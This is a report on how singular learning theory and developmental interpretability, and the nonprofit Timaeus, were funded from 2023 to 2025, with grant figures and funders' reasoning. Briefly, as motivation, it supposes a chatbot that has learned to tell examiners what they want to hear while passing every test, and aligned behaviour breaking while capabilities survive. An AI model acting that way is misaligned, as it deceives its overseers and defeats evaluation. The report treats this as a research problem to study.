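# Funding singular learning theory and developmental interpretability as alignment research

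## What is singular learning theory, and who brought it to AI alignment?

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a branch of mathematical statistics that connects the geometry of a model's errors to how the model learns. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it over about twenty years, mostly with his own students and a few collaborators. In 2023 a small group of mathematicians and physicists began applying it to AI safety under the name developmental interpretability, and founded a nonprofit, Timaeus, to do so. Donors interested in AI risk paid for the work. In 2026 Timaeus merged into a larger nonprofit, Resolution, which received $160 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Much of the case for these grants rests on the claim that SLT, unlike earlier theory of idealised agents, yields predictions that researchers can check against real training runs.

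### Alignment, training and generalisation

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what people want in a way that fits their preferences and ethical principles. Lin (2023), in *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, includes the case where the system is more intelligent than the people. The problem is hard partly because nobody writes down the rules by which a chatbot answers a question. A chatbot runs on a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out more or less random. During training, software feeds the network examples and computes a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right ones. It then adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. This procedure is called gradient descent, or stochastic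 gradient descent (SGD) when each step uses a small random set of examples. People often picture training as walking downhill on a landscape where each point on the ground is one setting of the parameters and the height is the loss.

Training minimises the loss on the examples at hand, but the engineer wants small error on new data, as Isola (2024) explains in *Lecture 6* of a deep learning course at MIT. Success on new data is called generalisation, and classical statistics explains it badly for neural networks. These networks often have enough parameters to classify their training data perfectly, so classical statistics predicts that they should perform badly on new data. They still perform well, as the page for a 2023 Amsterdam workshop, *Machine learning, singularity theory and phase transitions*, points out.

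The more specific worry for safety is that two networks can perform equally well on the training data but compute their answers in fundamentally different ways, and so behave differently on new inputs. For example, one chatbot may have learned to tell the truth and another to tell examiners what they want to hear, yet their answers may match on every question the examiners think to ask. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, conclude that standard testing alone cannot give assurance about a widely deployed, generally intelligent system.

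One response is interpretability, which means looking inside the network. Its best-known branch, mechanistic interpretability, takes a finished network and tries to break it down into features (the concepts it represents) and circuits (the groups of parameters that carry out a particular computation). Another response is to find a theory of how training data shapes what a network learns. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, compares today's situation to the early age of steam, when engineers needed a science of engines to prevent disasters. The comparison is a fair reason to want some theory of learning, but it doesn't show whether SLT is the right one.

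### What Watanabe's theory is about

Textbook statistics mostly assumes that each setting of a model's parameters gives a different model. For example, any change to the slope or intercept of a straight line changes the line. With more data, the plausible settings concentrate around the best one in a bell curve. Neural networks break this assumption. In many of them, doubling the parameters that feed into a unit and halving those that lead out of it leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Statisticians call such models singular, which gives singular learning theory (SLT) its name. Daniel Murfet, the University of Melbourne mathematician who did most to bring SLT to alignment, said in episode 31 of AXRP (2024), a podcast on AI risk, that symmetries like this one are everywhere and rather boring. What matters, he said, is that solutions to a task can differ in how, and how much, their parameters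 can vary without changing behaviour. A solution with more of this freedom is more degenerate, and also effectively simpler, because fewer of its parameters make any difference.

Watanabe worked out how Bayesian learning behaves in such models. A Bayesian learner spreads its belief over all possible parameter settings and updates it as data comes in. In a singular model, a region of settings gains belief both for fitting the data and for being degenerate. When there is little data, a crude and simple solution can hold most of the belief. As data accumulates, fit counts for more, and the belief can jump to a quite different region that is more complex and more accurate. SLT calls such a jump a phase transition, a term borrowed from physics.

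SLT did not begin as AI safety research. Neural networks were among Watanabe's original motives, but most of the theoretical results concern other models, and statisticians use one of his tools, a criterion for choosing between models, in ordinary applied work. MPI CBG, a Max Planck institute in Dresden, will host a meeting on SLT in late October 2026, and the organisers describe the work as dispersed across several communities.

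### How it reached alignment

Murfet came to the theory from pure mathematics. He had spent decades on algebraic geometry and related subjects when the Go-playing program AlphaGo and an early paper on scaling laws (the regular way networks improve with size and data) persuaded him that deep learning had serious scientific content. He opened Watanabe's book, decided it could not possibly be true and put it away, but later came back to it. He told AXRP that the people working on SLT at that time were Watanabe, his students and a few others, mostly in Japan.

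The link to alignment came from Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a doctoral student at University College London, who wrote to Murfet to ask what SLT could offer. Murfet missed the first email, and when he did reply, he said he did not think SLT was relevant. The alignment research he could follow as a mathematician was by people like Vanessa Kosoy and Scott Garrabrant, who study idealised reasoners and decision-makers. This line of research, called agent foundations, is associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and it seemed to him a long way from statistical learning theory. The contrast between SLT and agent foundations later became part of the case for funding.

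Murfet changed his mind after more reading and many conversations with a former master's student, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts. He took his statement of the problem from an argument by Nate Soares of MIRI. Developers try to align a model largely by engineering its training data, such as by adding examples of the answers people prefer. But some patterns in data are deeper than others, in that they explain more. The patterns behind reasoning and planning may be written deeply into the network, and the good behaviour developers add only shallowly. When the model then meets conditions unlike its training, the good behaviour could break while the capabilities survive. SLT might help explain how structure in data becomes structure in a network, and which structures last. Murfet told AXRP that this was a motivating story without much support so far.

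His first written proposal, the "SLT for Alignment" plan, sketched connections between SLT and mechanistic interpretability. It grew out of seminars at metauni, an online learning community he had founded, and reached few people outside that circle. The wider alignment community heard about SLT from a series of posts by Jesse Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel on LessWrong, the forum where much of the field's discussion takes place. In a later grant application on Manifund, a funding platform, the team credited the two with being first to make the case for SLT on LessWrong.

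Hoogland had a master's degree in theoretical physics and had co-founded a health-technology start-up. He wrote the best-known post of the series, *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, in a training programme for alignment researchers, where Evan Hubinger mentored him. The trick is that a network can vary how many parameters it effectively uses, so a huge network may in practice be a modest one. Hoogland was keen on the theory and fairly open about its weak points. He tentatively thought it had practical use, because toy models did show the predicted phase transitions. His main doubt was whether a theory of Bayesian inference applies to SGD at all.

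### The 2023 summit and the research agenda

The two communities met in Berkeley at the Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit, from 19 June to 1 July 2023. The first week was for introductory lectures, live-streamed from the Topos Institute, a mathematics research institute, and the second was for research talks. According to the application on Manifund, about 140 people took part online and 40 in person. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, took a week off to listen to the lectures. He remembered wishing Hoogland well when Hoogland told him about a "weird math theory" at an earlier conference, but said that by some point in 2023 it seemed to be all anyone talked about.

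The summit led to a research agenda, *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, which Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, Murfet and Stan van Wingerden published on LessWrong on 12 July 2023. Van Wingerden was a physicist who had been chief technology officer of an algorithmic trading firm. The name comes from developmental biology. A biologist can understand an animal's organs by following the embryo's development, and the four researchers proposed to understand a network by following its internal structure through training, one phase transition at a time.

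They had two main examples. The first was the induction head, a part of a language model that helps it continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. Other researchers had found that induction heads form over a short stretch of training. The second was a toy model of superposition, a tiny network that packs more features into its parameters than seem to fit. If other important structures also formed in transitions, researchers could detect when a change happened and which parameters it involved. At a minimum, they would know when and where to apply existing interpretability tools. More ambitiously, a developer might halt a training run as a dangerous capability began to form.

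*Towards Developmental Interpretability* rests on the conjecture that most of what deep learning researchers loosely call phase transitions are phase transitions in Watanabe's sense. It acknowledges that this link was unproven. Watanabe's transitions happen to a Bayesian probability distribution over parameters, whereas a training run follows a single point, and in physics a single particle does not have phase transitions.

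They also listed four ways the programme could fail. Too few important structures might form in transitions. Transitions might be too frequent for anyone to pick out the significant ones. Each transition might involve most of the network, so that researchers would have to interpret the whole thing afresh every time. Or the structures might form separately, with no way to combine them into an account of the finished model. Experiments can provide evidence on all four, and the authors gave themselves six months of "sanity checks" to find out whether the approach was viable. But they set no thresholds. Their working hypothesis was that "enough" structure emerges in transitions, and they did not say how much would be enough, which left much to their later judgement.

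Kosoy, whose work Murfet had once found distant from his own, later reviewed the post for LessWrong. She considered the agenda one of the most interesting in alignment because it applied a powerful mathematical tool directly to deep learning and balanced theory with experiment. But she would have made generalisation the central focus, since SLT might explain it whether or not phase transitions turned out to matter.

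### Timaeus, its people and its funders

The group announced Timaeus on 22 October 2023, naming it after the dialogue in which Plato matches the elements of the world to regular solids. *Announcing Timaeus* concedes that Plato's idea is wrong but says it contains the germ of the thought that mathematics can explain nature. Hoogland became executive director, van Wingerden handled operations and finances, and Gietelink Oldenziel handled strategy and outreach. The first research assistants included George Wang. Murfet, who had set the research agenda, remained a professor in Melbourne. The summer's grant application listed him as part of the core team, but versions of the announcement differ on whether he was. Hubinger, Hoogland's former mentor, became an adviser, as did David Dalrymple.

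Much of the mathematics came from Melbourne, where Murfet worked with the statistician Susan Wei and several doctoral students. In a later AXRP episode, *38.2* (2024), Hoogland said that Murfet and his students concentrated on theory and Timaeus on applications, with the aim of scaling the tools up to the largest models as quickly as possible. One of the Melbourne students, Edmund Lau, later joined the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), where he has played a leading role in a call for research in learning theory, according to a November 2025 programme at the University of Sydney.

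The founders saw a risk that a better theory of learning could also help companies build more capable systems. In their Manifund application, they judged this risk quite low for the first year but were less confident about the longer term. They decided what to publish project by project.

The first funding, $142,000, came through Manifund, which gives chosen individuals, called regrantors, a budget to award at their own discretion. Hubinger, one of the four people who led the grant, had mentored the executive director and was now also an adviser.

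Five other funders recur in this report. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) pools donations and makes mostly small grants to individuals and young organisations. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) also pools donations, but funds only AI safety. Open Philanthropy, by far the largest of the private funders, drew most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. UK AISI, the only government body among the five, studies the risks of advanced AI and also funds outside alignment research.

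## Who paid for the work from 2023 to 2025, and how much?

Public records show about $2.65 million in awards to Timaeus between August 2023 and the end of 2025. Open Philanthropy gave 59 per cent of that in January 2025. Before then, the group received much smaller sums, mostly from Jaan Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and from the regrantors on Manifund. The true total is higher, because LTFF, AISTOF and UK AISI also made grants whose amounts have not been found. Manifund reports a further grant of $2 million, which remains unconfirmed.

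### The first grant and what it bought

In the summer of 2023 the team applied to Manifund to fund its six months of sanity checks. Nobody else had yet agreed to fund the team. It had sent similar but broader requests to SFF and Lightspeed Grants, a parallel grant programme whose largest donor was also Tallinn.

Eight donations came through Manifund, the largest for $100,000. They total $144,650, according to the transaction list on Hoogland's Manifund profile (2026), and he withdrew all of it. *Reviewing AI safety regranting* (Richardson, 2025) attributes $143,200 to four regrantors: Evan Hubinger, Rachel Weinberg, Marcus Abramovitch and Ryan Kidd. That leaves $1,450 from everyone else. Some sources give a total of $142,000, which probably dates from before a last gift of $3,000.

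The money came when less funding was available to projects concerned with the long-term future, according to *April 2023*, a report on LTFF's grants (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). LTFF had raised its bar for grants at the end of 2022. By July 2023 it had just under $1 million in reserve, about a month's spending, and had put on hold roughly the weakest 40 per cent of the grants that still cleared the bar.

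Hoogland later told Manifund that its early support let the team start months sooner. He was also "pretty sure" that it helped them win later grants, because other funders could see in public who was backing the work and why. The first claim fits the dates. The team's applications to SFF and Lightspeed were still pending when it applied to Manifund, and Lightspeed gave Timaeus nothing in its first round of payments. The second claim is harder to check, because SFF gives no reasons for individual awards in its announcements. Richardson, who works for Manifund and so has an interest in the answer, thinks Timaeus would probably have received the later money anyway, which would mean that the regrantors mainly helped it start sooner.

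### Tallinn's first award

SFF made its award in its round for the second half of 2023. Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists $426,000 for Timaeus from Tallinn through SFF's own process and another $29,400 from him through Lightspeed. The total of $455,400 accounts for the $455,000 that Manifund (2026) reports. Richardson's figure of $500,000 for SFF's grant looks like a loose rounding. The two amounts don't overlap, because SFF settled its own amounts after Lightspeed's and took Lightspeed's into account to avoid overfunding people who had applied to both.

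To divide its money, SFF appoints evaluators, called recommenders, who each estimate how valuable further funding would be for each applicant. An algorithm then simulates an allocation by taking the recommenders in turn and assigning money according to their estimates. The recommenders discuss the result, revise their estimates and run the simulation again. The donors decide how much to defer to each recommender, and can adjust the final amounts.

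SFF cautions that this system favours projects that excite at least one recommender over projects that excite every recommender. The award to Timaeus could therefore reflect strong enthusiasm from one or two recommenders or milder support from several, and the published figures don't show which.

Timaeus also received a small share of Tallinn's giving. Its $455,400 was about 2 per cent of the $21.29 million that SFF expected its donors to distribute in connection with the round.

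### The shortfall of 2024

In mid-2024 Timaeus had the equivalent of 6.5 full-time staff and enough money to last until 1 January 2025. It returned to Manifund for another $670,000, to spend over eight months. Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, the application, sets out where the money would go:

- $355,000 for researchers and research assistants
- $145,000 for the core team and support staff
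- $55,000 for computing
- $30,000 for travel and research retreats
- $85,000 for a reserve and for the costs of fiscal sponsorship, an arrangement in which an established charity receives and administers money for a project

Three quarters of the budget was for people. The team also broke the budget down by purpose: $100,000 to finish projects that already had part of their funding, $410,000 for projects that had none, and $160,000 to speed up the work with two more research assistants and more computing.

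Timaeus received $80,680, or 12 per cent of what it had asked for. Two gifts, of $50,000 and $30,000, made up nearly all of it. The donations covered slightly less than one month of the plan, which would have cost about $84,000 a month.

The shortfall affected which of its four proposed new projects the team pursued. It went straight to the last, working with UK AISI on a test that would examine how a model arrives at its answers as well as whether they are right. In his closing report, Hoogland wrote that the team never tried to complete all four projects, partly because of the missing money and partly because its priorities changed as the research went on.

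SFF filled more of the gap. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $343,000 for Timaeus, again from Tallinn. This includes a $40,000 speculation grant, an advance that SFF makes before a round is complete. By then SFF had divided its recommenders into a main track and two specialised ones, for fairness and freedom, and the whole $343,000 came from the main track.

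The two awards of 2024 totaled $423,680, enough for about five months at the rate in the Manifund budget. But Timaeus had been spending less than that. It expected the $800,000 it had raised since October 2023 to last about fifteen months, which is roughly $53,000 a month. At that rate, the new money would have lasted about eight months. Without a larger donor, Timaeus would probably have run short of money sometime between late spring and early autumn of 2025.

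### Open Philanthropy arrives

Open Philanthropy was the larger donor. *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025), a grant page from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, lists two grants totaling $1,557,000, awarded in January 2025. Open Philanthropy's own list of grants gives the same total. Neither source shows how the money was divided between the two grants or how long it was meant to last.

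This was more than two and a half times what Manifund's donors and Tallinn had awarded in 2023, and would have covered a year and a half at the monthly rate in the 2024 budget. The stated purpose, operating expenses, is broad, but salaries had dominated that budget, so most of the money probably went to keeping and hiring staff. Hoogland wrote in August 2026 that Timaeus had "grown a lot" since the Manifund project, but did not say how many people the grants paid for.

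Timaeus may have received a second, larger award. Manifund writes that Timaeus received two grants in 2025 from Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy was by then called, of "$2m and $1.5m". The smaller figure matches the $1,557,000, but Open Philanthropy counts that sum as two grants, so Manifund's pair cannot be the same two. Either Timaeus won another $2 million later in the year or Manifund made a mistake. Hoogland confirms in his closing report that Coefficient Giving provided funds, but he gives no amounts. Because the $2 million is unconfirmed, the totals below exclude it unless noted.

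Tallinn gave again in 2025, this time mostly through a matching pledge. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $276,000 for Timaeus. Of this, $70,000 was an outright speculation grant and $206,000 was a pledge under which Tallinn would add 75 cents to each dollar that Timaeus raised elsewhere. To claim the full match, Timaeus had to raise about $275,000 from other donors by 30 September 2026. The announcement predates that deadline, so it does not show whether Timaeus claimed the money. The reported $2 million grant would have been more than enough, if it exists and if SFF accepted it as outside money.

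SFF might have offered Timaeus less than $276,000 if Timaeus had not agreed to take part of the money as a matching pledge. SFF's algorithm boosted applicants who accepted such pledges, because the pledges would also bring in outside funds. The source of the support within SFF had also shifted. Recommenders on the freedom track accounted for $195,000 of the award and those on the main track for $80,000, although SFF notes that recommenders often crossed between tracks that year.

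The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) simulated what its recommenders would have done with a bigger budget and published the results in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). Timaeus would have received another $100,000 if the round had been $5 million larger, and $450,000 if it had been $15 million larger. The $450,000 was the eighth highest figure on the list. SFF offered these figures as suggestions to other donors, and nobody had committed the money.

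### The ledger

The table below lists the awards to Timaeus. The SFF figures are for grants that SFF recommended and expected Tallinn to pay, while the Manifund figures are for donations the project received.

| Date | Who gave the money | Amount | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| From August 2023 | Manifund regrantors and small donors | $144,650 | Transactions listed by Hoogland |
| Late 2023 | Jaan Tallinn, through SFF and Lightspeed | $455,400 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
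| By mid-2024 | LTFF and AISTOF together | About $200,000 | Estimate from the $800,000 total given by Timaeus |
| From mid-2024 | Manifund donors | $80,680 | Transactions listed by Hoogland; Timaeus sought $670,000 |
| Second half of 2024 | Jaan Tallinn, through SFF | $343,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| January 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $1,557,000 | Good Ventures; two grants |
| 2025 | Jaan Tallinn, through SFF | $70,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund; outright grant |
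| 2025 | Jaan Tallinn, through SFF | Up to $206,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund; conditional on matching donations |
| 2025 | Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | $2 million | Manifund only; unconfirmed |
| Date unclear | UK AISI | Unknown | Hoogland confirms grants but gives no amounts |

Jaan Tallinn supplied 76 per cent of the funding with published amounts in 2023, and Manifund's donors supplied 24 per cent. In 2024 Tallinn's share was 81 per cent and the Manifund donors' share was 19 per cent. These figures exclude grants from the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, because those grants have no precise dates.

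Open Philanthropy gave 96 per cent of the confirmed funding in 2025, or 85 per cent if Timaeus claimed all of Tallinn's matching pledge. Its share would rise to between 93 and 98 per cent if the unconfirmed $2 million were included. Including UK AISI's funding would lower all these figures by an unknown amount.

Over the three years, Open Philanthropy accounted for 59 per cent of the $2.65 million, Tallinn for 33 per cent and Manifund's donors for about 8.5 per cent. The total would be about $5.1 million, excluding any money from UK AISI, if the LTFF and AISTOF estimate is right, Timaeus claimed the whole matching pledge and the $2 million grant is real.

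### Funders without published amounts

LTFF and AISTOF together gave Timaeus an estimated $200,000. Timaeus wrote in mid-2024 that it had secured $800,000 since October 2023 from Manifund, SFF, LTFF and AISTOF. The first Manifund grant and Tallinn's 2023 awards account for $600,050 of that, which leaves about $200,000 for LTFF and AISTOF. That would be a quarter of the total, and more than Manifund's regrantors gave.

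The result depends on what Timaeus included. The remainder falls to $160,000 if SFF had already advanced the $40,000 from its 2024 award, and rises above $300,000 if Timaeus left out the Manifund donations that came in before October. The sum can't be divided between the two funds.

AISTOF's contribution must have been among its early grants, since the fund started in September 2023, according to Schmidt Sciences' *JueYan Zhang*. Zhang, a former hedge fund professional, runs the fund. It has since raised more than $30 million and committed over 150 grants, according to Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund*. Manifund lists only 46 projects funded by AISTOF, worth $4.6 million, so much of what the fund supports probably isn't listed there.

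LTFF publishes more, but it lets grantees opt out of its public reports. Bergal and colleagues report that 52 of its 327 grantees did so in the sixteen months to April 2023, for grants worth $1.41 million. The missing grant can't be among these, because Timaeus didn't exist yet. But because grantees can opt out, a grant's absence from LTFF's reports is weak evidence that LTFF never made it.

The most significant unknown is how much UK AISI contributed. Hoogland lists its grants among the sources that kept Timaeus going after the Manifund shortfall, and he credits it with funding a 2025 paper on model complexity. The amounts might be small compared with Open Philanthropy's, or they might considerably change each funder's share for 2025. The Gradient Institute, a Sydney nonprofit, also paid an unknown amount toward some joint projects.

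### How separate the funders were

Manifund, SFF, LTFF, AISTOF, Open Philanthropy and UK AISI all funded the work, but some of them also funded each other, so their grants were not six fully independent endorsements. Open Philanthropy had supplied about 45 per cent of LTFF's funding in 2022, and in 2023 it offered to match small donors' gifts to LTFF two to one, up to $3.5 million. Tallinn gave LTFF $564,000 through SFF in the round in which he first funded Timaeus. SFF also recommended $90,000 for Manifund in 2024. Some of the money that reached Timaeus through the smaller funders may therefore have come from the two largest donors, Open Philanthropy and Tallinn.

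Some of the people involved also had more than one role. Zhang, who runs AISTOF, also makes speculation grants for SFF. Hoogland thanked Adam Gleave by name for the 2024 Manifund money. Gleave advised Timaeus informally, and his organisation, FAR AI, ran the shared office where Hoogland worked. Gleave disclosed both connections, and Manifund lets people with such ties recommend grants if they declare them. By 2026 Hoogland was recommending projects to Zhang, including one by a former Timaeus engineer, which Zhang funded. Hoogland disclosed that tie.

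Each new grant added less independent evidence of the work's quality than the number of funders suggests. This doesn't mean the grants were improper. Different people still made the decisions, and in a small field the people who understand a new theory tend to know each other.

### Grants to other SLT researchers

The figures above exclude money that went to SLT work outside Timaeus. In 2023 SFF gave $20,000, through the Center for Applied Rationality, to the organisers of the Berkeley summit. In the same round Tallinn gave $50,900, through Lightspeed, to a project listed as "Carroll Developmental Interpretability". The grantee was presumably Liam Carroll, then an independent researcher, who later worked with Timaeus and the Gradient Institute. These two awards total $70,900.

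Funding for the mathematicians in Melbourne is harder to trace. SFF's announcements for 2023, 2024 and 2025 list no award under the names of Daniel Murfet, Susan Wei or their university. Murfet was a professor there in 2023 and 2024, so the university presumably paid for much of his time in those years. So early donors to Timaeus benefited from theoretical work they did not have to fund in full, and the recorded grants understate what the research cost.

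The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) may have become a source of money for this wider group. Its Alignment Project, a grant programme with an international group of partners, began in July 2025 with over £15 million. It drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and chose 60. The institute's announcement, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, puts the total now available at £27 million and lists AISTOF among the new partners. Learning theory is one of the fields the programme funds. The announcement describes three of the 60 projects in detail. None of them is an SLT project, but one, at Stanford, shares with SLT the aim of making it easier to predict which solution a training run will reach.

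Some of the same donors, evidently including Tallinn and LTFF, also funded agent foundations research. LTFF gave Vanessa Kosoy $100,000 to cover half her stipend for two years, and MIRI paid the other half. In 2025 SFF recommended two awards totaling $244,000 for the Agent Foundations Field Network, slightly less than it recommended for Timaeus.

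## Why did funders back it, and how did the case differ from that for agent theory?

The early donors mostly backed people they knew and a quick test of an idea that some admitted they did not fully understand. Ryan Kidd and Adam Gleave both explained their support publicly, but neither compared SLT with agent foundations. The comparison here draws on what Timaeus wrote about its methods and what Open Philanthropy wrote about theoretical research in 2016 and 2025.

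### What the early donors wrote

Evan Hubinger had mentored Hoogland, so he knew the quality of Hoogland's work firsthand. Richardson considers this the ideal use of a regrantor. Donors can learn from public sources that Hubinger is a good researcher, but only Hubinger knows which of the people he has taught are worth backing. In a post introducing that year's regrantors, Manifund (2025) borrowed the rule "Fund people, not projects" from start-up investing.

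The project was short and cheap. In its 2023 application on Manifund, the team proposed to look for phase transitions in a range of networks and compare its findings with the structures that standard interpretability methods find in the trained networks. Richardson writes that the project would succeed if it established whether the agenda was viable, even if it produced no important papers. That is a sensible way to fund a new theory, since a clear negative result after six months would have saved later donors a lot of money. But the team wrote that it expected to "confirm" that the programme was viable, and the same people would judge the result and, if it was positive, run the larger programme.

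Kidd gave $20,000. He co-directs MATS, where Hoogland trained, and thought developmental interpretability was promising and underexplored. He hoped it would eventually help researchers predict and steer dangerous capabilities such as deception. Hoogland had also impressed him and responded well to criticism, and Murfet was determined to build Australia's first dedicated academic AI safety lab. Kidd knew many physicists and mathematicians who wanted to work on AI safety but had no obvious way in, and they could apply their skills to this theory. The team had told him it needed money within a week to hire another research assistant, and the larger funders were slower. One paper cost about $40,000, so Kidd paid for half of one and invited other regrantors to pay for the rest.

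He had read several of the team's posts and watched several of its talks but still did not feel that he entirely grasped the research direction. He wrote that he could have spent longer on it but was confident enough for a $20,000 grant, which seems reasonable.

Gleave was more sceptical. In his comment on Timaeus's 2024 application, he praised the team for quickly assembling good people who worked well together and for helping to popularise the study of networks as they train. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, had taken up a similar approach. But Gleave had not evaluated the research in depth and asked other donors not to defer to him. He did not understand SLT well enough to say whether the approach was tractable. He had also seen other attractive theories of deep learning, such as the neural tangent kernel, turn out to explain little, so he would need more evidence than usual before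 he believed this one. If SLT proved a dead end, he expected the team to notice and move on to something else valuable.

Gleave declared two conflicts of interest, one of which was financial. His organisation, FAR AI, might earn a little rent if Timaeus hired more people in the Bay Area. Austin Chen of Manifund approved the grant and said Timaeus had been among the projects that most excited Manifund's regrantors the year before.

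The commenters deferred a good deal to other people's judgment. Kidd cited Hubinger's endorsement. Richardson, who says he is not well placed to judge the agenda, relied on endorsements from Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth, two respected theorists. Manifund thinks Hubinger's and Kidd's public comments helped Timaeus raise more from SFF. If so, a fair amount of the early money depended on a few people's opinion of the theory, and at least one of those comments came from someone who was unsure that he understood it.

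### Open Philanthropy's explanation

Open Philanthropy gave a much larger sum but published much less about it. Its explanation for the January 2025 grants, in Good Ventures' *Timaeus* (2025), is one short paragraph. It says that Timaeus wants to use SLT to understand how training data and architecture determine the way models generalise, and that this "could lead to valuable applications in AI alignment". Open Philanthropy did not publish its view of the research Timaeus had already done, its doubts, or the results it hoped to see before giving more. It also did not say whether it had asked any outside expert to assess the theory.

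Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), a call for technical research on AI safety, gives a better idea of the funder's thinking. It offered roughly $40 million over five months. Applications closed in April 2025, three months after the Timaeus grants, so the call shows what the funder valued at about that time but doesn't establish why it made those grants.

The call covers 21 research areas. Open Philanthropy marked some as favourites and others as areas where it would set a high bar. SLT falls under the theoretical study of inductive biases, which received neither mark. An inductive bias is a tendency of training to reach one solution when others would fit the data equally well. Open Philanthropy placed this area under the heading "Trust from first principles". People trust nuclear power plants and rockets because validated theories explain how they work, and Open Philanthropy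 wanted something similar for AI. Hoogland makes much the same argument using steam engines.

Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the detailed guide to the 21 areas, mentions SLT but does not favour it. One of its example projects is a study of how real deep learning differs from the idealised limits in SLT, the neural tangent kernel and other theories. Open Philanthropy also cited work by Hoogland and colleagues as a way to analyse a network by tracking how its internal structure changes during training. It evidently knew the Timaeus research and took it seriously, but considered the gap between SLT and real networks an open problem.

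Open Philanthropy required applicants in this area to avoid relying heavily on assumptions that would fail in realistic settings, and to check that real neural networks do not commonly violate their claims. It also preferred theorists to test their ideas in toy models first and in language models as soon as possible. It preferred experiments to mathematics when an experiment could answer a question about today's models. It wanted theory for questions that experiments cannot settle alone, such as how a model would behave across every possible input.

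Open Philanthropy marked research on the nature of agency with a dagger in its list of research areas. It wrote that progress there had been extremely difficult and "divorced from real-world AI systems", and that the topic had proved more intellectually appealing than tractable. It preferred, but did not require, that proposals link to experiments. Supporters of SLT draw a similar contrast with agent theory. But Open Philanthropy also conceded that it might lack the expertise to recognise a useful proposal about agency, and that its list favoured areas its evaluators already knew.

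### Agent foundations in two examples

The first example is logical induction. The trillionth decimal digit of π is fixed, but someone who has not calculated it might sensibly put the chance that it is a 7 at 10 per cent. Standard probability theory does not allow this, because it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs and so has no doubts about arithmetic. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published a way to handle such doubts. MIRI described it as a method that "outpaces deduction" in giving reasonable probabilities to mathematical conjectures.

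The method works like a betting market. Each day it sets a price between 0 and 1 for a contract on each mathematical statement, and treats that price as the statement's probability. The contract is worth 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, and a separate program slowly works through proofs to find out which. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited gains while risking only limited losses. If the market kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 0.2, a trader could make unlimited gains by betting against it on each digit. The prices must therefore settle near 0.1, unless the digits have a pattern that a fast program could find. MIRI's researchers proved that a computer program can meet this criterion, although the one they described is far too slow for practical use.

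The second example, embedded agency, concerns agents that are part of the world they reason about. Textbook models of decision-making treat an agent like someone playing a video game, who sits outside the game, sees the screen and presses buttons. A real agent has to fit inside its world, so it cannot hold a complete model of that world, and it may have to reason about changes to its own program.

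This leads to some odd problems. In one example, an agent that knows its own program must choose between a $5 note and a $10 note. It searches for proofs about what each choice would bring and picks the better one. If it finds a proof that taking the $10 note would earn it nothing, it takes the $5. In formal logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so the absurd statement is true because the agent never takes the $10. The agent has chosen badly without making a logical error. The underlying problem is how to define what would happen if a system did something that its own program rules out.

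### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy had to decide how much to give MIRI, and found its research hard to assess, so it organised a review of five papers and results that MIRI considered noteworthy. Four dealt with uncertainty about logical statements, and one with systems that reason about computations like their own. The reviewers of the written papers included seven computer science professors, a graduate student and four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, among them Christopher Olah, a pioneer of mechanistic interpretability, and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and its relevance to safety. MIRI had not yet written up one of the five results, logical induction, so only Dewey and Paul Christiano, another adviser, reviewed it, after MIRI presented it to them.

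Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress, and that agent foundations had little potential to reduce risks from advanced AI compared with other research it might support. Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with the notable exception of one paper. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers generally did not think that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for safety. They strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

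The funder was less sure about the research's relevance than about its progress. Some advisers thought versions of it could have significant value, and Christiano, who had thought about the subject the longest, tended to be the most optimistic. MIRI had predicted that, even if it had made real progress, the reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion. If MIRI was right, the poor reviews were weak evidence against its work. But a funder has little basis for backing research whose value becomes clear only after long discussion with the researchers.

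Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite its doubts. Those doubts had led it to decide against $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It still gave something because its assessment might be wrong, and because MIRI brought people and unusual ideas into a very small field and had been early to describe the alignment problem in detail. Some of MIRI's staff had also begun research closer to machine learning, which might turn out better.

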